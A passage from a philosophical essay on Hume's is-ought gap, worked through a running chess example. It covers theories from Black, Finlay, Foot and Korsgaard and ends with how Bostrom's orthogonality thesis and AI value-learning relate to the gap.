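All this assumes that there is an unqualified "should" to contrast with Black's. Finlay denies this, arguing that every "ought" is relative to some end. On his account, "In order to earn money, you must have a job" means that you have a job in every possible situation where you earn money and the relevant circumstances hold. The words "in order to" add the end to the circumstances. He thinks "ought" works in the same way, but with probabilities. "It ought to rain tomorrow" means that rain is more likely than the alternatives. "In order to achieve E, Fischer ought to do A" means that, given the circumstances and that E comes about, Fischer is more likely to do A than any alternative act.

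This looks backwards, because what Fischer ought to do shouldn't depend on which move he is likely to make. Finlay responds by treating all available acts as equally likely before taking the end into account. If the end is mate on this move, queen to g7 then has a probability of 1.

Suppose instead that the end is just winning and, using invented figures for the five moves compared earlier, that Fischer is certain to win after queen to g7, has a 95 per cent chance after queen to h7 and a 90 per cent chance after queen to f4 (he may blunder), and can't win after the other two. Given that he wins, the probability that he played queen to g7 is 1/(1 + 0.95 + 0.9), or about 35 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for queen to h7 and 32 per cent for queen to f4. So he ought to play queen to g7 in order to win, although it isn't the only move that can win.

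On this analysis, the "ought" does not depend on what Fischer wants. In order to mate, he ought to make the queen move even if he is hoping for a draw. Black's first premise would serve only to show listeners which end the speaker has in mind. Finlay thinks that people who say flatly that Fischer ought to keep his promise are using the same "ought" for rhetorical effect, with the end left unstated.

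On Finlay's theory every "should" is relative to an aim, so it is much less embarrassing for Black that his is. But the conclusion then becomes a factual statement about probabilities. The theory also has trouble explaining disagreement. If one spectator says that Fischer should checkmate the child and another says that he should resign, they seem to contradict each other, but on Finlay's account both may be right, one about winning and the other about keeping promises. Smart holds that two people can agree on every scientific fact and still disagree about what ought to be done. The spectators seem to be an example, since they agree about what each end requires.

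Philippa Foot also challenged Kant's contrast, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). If we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train, we withdraw the advice when we learn that he doesn't want to go where it goes. We don't withdraw a moral "should" when we learn that someone doesn't care about morality. Foot accepts this difference, but points out that the "should" of etiquette also applies to people who don't care about it. Under the rules of etiquette, someone should answer a third-person invitation in the third person even if he thinks the rule is silly, yet few philosophers think he must have a reason to obey it. So the fact that a "should" applies regardless of desires doesn't show that it gives everyone a reason to act. Foot concluded that someone who rejects morality may be wicked without being irrational, and that people have reason to be moral because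 they care about things like justice and other people's welfare. She later abandoned this view, and in *Natural Goodness* (2001) she based moral reasons on what human beings need to live well.

If Foot's 1972 article is right, moral considerations give people reasons in much the way that Fischer's aim gives him one. Nesbitt, who also wrote replies to Black (1973) and Foot, rejects this in *An Objectivist Account of Morals* (1977). He argues that moral considerations give everyone reasons, whatever their desires, but he acknowledges that it is hard to explain how a mere fact could do this. In an example he borrows from D. H. Monro, the fact that buttercups are yellow is no reason to pick them unless you like yellow. Foot avoids the difficulty by making moral reasons depend on what people care about.

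Even so, her view wouldn't let Black derive moral conclusions from people's aims. She can say that the poisoner should not poison anyone even if he has no reason to stop. That "should" doesn't depend on anything he wants, so Black can't derive it from the only-means principle.

### A moral version of the argument

Jedynak's summary of Black's article includes no moral counterpart to the chess argument. The vivisection example that Ślęczek-Czakon attributes to Black contains a moral "ought", but its conclusion is only conditional.

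A moral version of the argument would need premises that don't depend on the agent's aims. For instance, one might argue that an act will cause someone pain and will make no other difference to anyone, so nobody should do it. The second premise rules out compensating benefits, such as a cure, without using value words, and the conclusion applies even to people who enjoy hurting others. But the only-means principle doesn't support this argument, because neither premise is about what anyone wants. The argument relies instead on the principle that nobody should cause pain when doing so makes no other difference to anyone. Someone who denied that principle would be callous, but it is hard to show that they had misunderstood "pain" or "should".

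## Can an agent's goals be derived from facts?

The chess argument starts with something Fischer wants and ends with something he should do. To see whether what he wants can also be derived from facts, suppose he needs to win this game to keep a title and has time for only one more move. He moves his queen to give checkmate, gives checkmate to win the game, and wins the game to keep the title.

Every link in this chain is a fact about chess or about the event. Keeping the title requires winning, winning now requires mate on this move, and mate requires the queen move, so keeping the title requires the queen move. If Fischer wants to keep the title, the only-means principle implies that he should make the queen move, and the argument doesn't need the wants in between. Those wants depend on his wanting the title. If the organizers announce that a draw is enough, he may stop caring about mate.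 But no fact about the board or the event makes the title worth wanting. He might say he wants it for the money, but that only adds a more basic want.

Hume followed a similar chain of reasons to its end in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). A man exercises to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful, but he can't say why he hates pain. Or he wants health so that he can work, to work so that he can earn money, and money because it buys pleasure. Such a chain can't go on forever, so something must be desirable "on its own account". Hume concludes that people's final goals rest on feeling, never on reason.

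The regress alone doesn't prove this, because a last purpose might still have something in its favour even when people have no further purpose to cite. Someone could say that pain is bad, and that this is a reason to avoid it even if avoiding it serves no further end. To rule this out, Hume needs his separate view that reason only discovers facts and relations, and that these move only people who have feelings about them.

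Botwinick, in *Hume on Is-Ought*, asks why the chain should stop at pain. He thinks Hume switches there from giving reasons to giving a cause, namely that human nature makes people avoid pain. Facts can yield a goal in that sense, since someone who knew enough about Fischer's upbringing and brain might deduce that he wants the title. But this would only explain why he wants it. Botwinick sees the same difficulty with moral judgements, because psychological laws can predict what people will judge, but not whether they judge correctly. He answers that, for Hume, a moral judgement is correct if it comes from sympathy. A defender of Hume's guillotine would ask why anyone ought to follow sympathy.

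### Human needs

Philippa Foot tried to go further by starting from facts about what people need. In "Moral Beliefs" (1958–59), she argued that everyone has a reason to avoid injury to their hands and eyes, because people need them for almost anything they might want to do. She said everyone has a similar reason to have courage and self-control, and tried to extend the argument to justice.

This "should" depends on wanting something, though not on wanting any particular thing. Foot's argument therefore resembles the chess argument, with almost any aim in place of Fischer's. It identifies means that are useful for nearly every aim, but no final goal. The argument is also much harder to make for justice than for eyesight. A poisoner needs steady hands and probably some courage, but it is doubtful that he needs to be just. By 1972 Foot herself no longer thought that everyone had a reason to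 be just.

According to Botwinick, Alasdair MacIntyre's 1959 article argues that it would be redundant to add the premise that people ought to do what is in everyone's long-term interest, because common interest is part of what "ought" means. Facts about what benefits everyone could then settle what people ought to aim at. Botwinick objects that this ignores Hume's criticism of William Wollaston, who held that actions are wrong because they tend to cause false beliefs. Hume replied that Wollaston first had to show that causing false beliefs is wrong. Similarly, someone who would gain by breaking a generally useful rule can ask whether he ought to keep it, and he doesn't seem to be misusing "ought".

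### Aims built into playing and acting

Christine Korsgaard looks for an aim that everyone who acts must have. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains this strategy, called constitutivism, by comparing action to chess. People aren't playing chess unless they are trying to checkmate their opponents, so the correct move for a player is the one most likely to lead to checkmate. If action also has a built-in aim, everyone who acts is subject to the standard it sets. Korsgaard thinks that this aim is self-constitution, or making oneself into a unified agent, and that people achieve it by acting on Kant's categorical imperative.

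If this works for chess, one could replace Black's premise about what Fischer wants with the fact that he is playing. But players don't always aim at mate. Katsafanas, who defends a form of constitutivism, notes that they can also aim at a draw. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, he considers an opponent who intends to lose, and says it ordinarily does no harm to describe him simply as playing chess. Fischer's game against the child, whom he has promised to let win, would be an example.

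Even if playing chess requires aiming at mate, nothing in chess requires anyone to play. Silverstein reports David Enoch's example of a player in a building about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should leave. Enoch thinks the same problem arises for agency. He imagines a "shmagent", who is much like an agent but lacks the aim built into agency, and asks what reason anyone has to be an agent instead.

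Some constitutivists reply that people can give up chess but not agency. Silverstein points out that people give up agency whenever they fall asleep. He prefers a reply that, in his view, J. David Velleman and Luca Ferrero suggest but don't fully work out. On this reply, asking for reasons to act is itself part of being an agent, so nobody can intelligibly ask for them from outside agency.

That seems a fair answer to Enoch's shmagent, but it doesn't show how much the built-in aim requires. A careful poisoner deliberates, plans and acts. If he has achieved the aim of agency, that aim gives him no reason to stop. If he hasn't, Korsgaard must explain what is defective about his agency, when he seems to act as effectively as anyone. A more demanding aim would rule out more wicked goals, but it would be harder to believe that every agent has it.

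### Bostrom's thesis about intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily arrive at good goals by itself. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. A superintelligent machine might therefore devote itself to counting grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. In the chess chain, greater intelligence would help the machine find the queen move but would not make it want the title.

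*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* calls Bostrom's orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Bostrom himself compares it with Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. The thesis differs from the is–ought gap because it concerns which minds are possible, while the gap concerns which conclusions follow from which premises.

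Hume's gap and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could each be true without the other. Suppose that no "ought" follows from facts, but that a law of psychology makes every mind capable of understanding suffering care about it. Then the gap exists and Bostrom's thesis is false. Now suppose that the facts entail that nobody should turn people into paperclips. A machine could draw this conclusion and do it anyway, as people sometimes do what they believe to be wrong. The gap is therefore compatible with Bostrom's thesis but gives it only limited support, by blocking the objection that a clever enough machine would deduce the right goals from the facts alone.

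Bostrom doesn't think his orthogonality thesis needs Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. An online reply, *the domain of orthogonality*, objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, they rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. The objection holds for agents who grasp those truths. Bostrom can answer that a highly intelligent agent might lack the faculty for grasping them, but that answer depends on his narrow definition of intelligence.

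More recent critics mostly argue that such combinations are unrealistic. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study robot behaviour, reports data that "appears to be challenging" Bostrom's thesis, because systems closer to general intelligence seem to have common sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. Both arguments are about which minds are likely to exist, while Bostrom's thesis is about which are possible. He had already granted that an evolved alien would probably care about things like food and injury, but denied that an artificial mind must.

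*Against Coercion* (2026) more optimistically suggests that any rational agent might recognize objective moral laws as binding, just as humans, machines and extraterrestrials would all accept the same correct proof. But accepting a proof requires only belief. The paper itself notes that agents can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, so a machine might recognize a moral law and still not follow it.

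### Learning values from behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes the alignment problem as, roughly, making sure that artificial agents "want what we want them to want". One approach is to have machines learn values by observing people. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, warn that this can involve deriving an "ought" from an "is". "Values" can mean what people prefer, which observation can reveal, or defensible ethical principles, which they think observation alone can't establish. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and began to repeat their racist remarks, even though the fact that people behave in racist ways doesn't imply that anyone ought to.

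One could add the premise that machines ought to have human values, whatever those are. Kim and colleagues accept that this closes the logical gap, but they ask what facts could justify the premise. An earlier version of their paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), discusses a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. Choosing polite pedestrians for it to learn from doesn't avoid the problem, because that choice already requires an ethical judgement. Kim and colleagues propose that ethical principles should set the conditions an action must meet, and that observation should be used only to check whether it meets them.

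Observed preferences don't justify themselves, but training a machine isn't making an argument. Tay's designers could have made the same mistake without believing that Tay *ought* to talk as Twitter users did. Hume's gap matters when someone infers what should be done from what the machine has learned.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise an earlier difficulty, which is that behaviour alone doesn't even reveal what people want. They represent a person's wants by a reward function R, which scores each act in each situation, and the person's way of choosing by a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. If π is everything the person would do in every situation, an explanation of π is any pair for which

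p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour. For example, suppose planner p with reward function R produces the observed behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. In chess terms, a Fischer who wants to mate and chooses well behaves like a Fischer who wants to avoid mating and always chooses badly. Watching more games wouldn't distinguish them, because they make the same move in every position.

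Simplicity gives us little reason to prefer the first explanation, since the second just reverses both parts and is only slightly more complicated. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that Fischer wants nothing and just happens to make these moves. A machine that tries to help Fischer could do badly if it is wrong about whether he wants to mate or to avoid it. If it has no information about his reward function, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the largest possible under some reward function. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with scientific theories, where the choice between two that always make the same predictions doesn't matter in practice.

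Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's is–ought problem, which is only partly right. What Fischer wants is itself a fact, so the result mainly concerns how anyone could know that Black's first premise is true. It has a normative element because an observer needs a standard of rational choice to decide which of Fischer's moves count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann think people can understand one another because they share assumptions of this kind, which they did not learn from observation alone.

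Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, applies Hume's gap to systems trained on people's rankings of a model's answers. Someone may prefer an answer out of moral conviction, on a whim, or because they misunderstood the options, and he says that no amount of further data about behaviour can settle which. Designers could assume that people have a utility function, a consistent scoring of outcomes, and estimate it from the data, but Spizzirri replies that this assumption is itself a normative commitment. However, he conflates the problem of finding out what people want with the problem of justifying it. With modest assumptions about how people choose, asking them again or explaining the options should often distinguish a whim from a conviction, but it wouldn't show that people ought to want what they sincerely want.

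### Whose goal goes into the premise?

Applying the chess argument to a machine requires specifying whose goal the first premise describes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes aligning AI with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Even a chess program can have a "goal" in at least three senses.

Suppose a chess program's designer has specified the goal of winning in as few moves as possible. In Fischer's position, the program should then move the queen to g7. But if it has regularly passed up immediate mates in earlier games to give extra checks, an observer might infer that it really aims to give as many checks as it can before winning, in which case queen to h7 is better. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises here too, since the program may instead be pursuing the designer's goal badly.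 Finally, the user may be a beginner who wants the game to continue so they can practise defending, in which case neither move is much use.

Each "should" is relative to a different aim, and none settles which aim the program ought to serve. Designers may often be able to bring the specified goal closer to the user's wish. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't simply assume future systems would need crudely stated goals, since language models already understand morality well and are much less prone to exploit badly worded instructions. But a system can understand a wish without sharing it, just as Botvinnik understands that Fischer wants to mate him.
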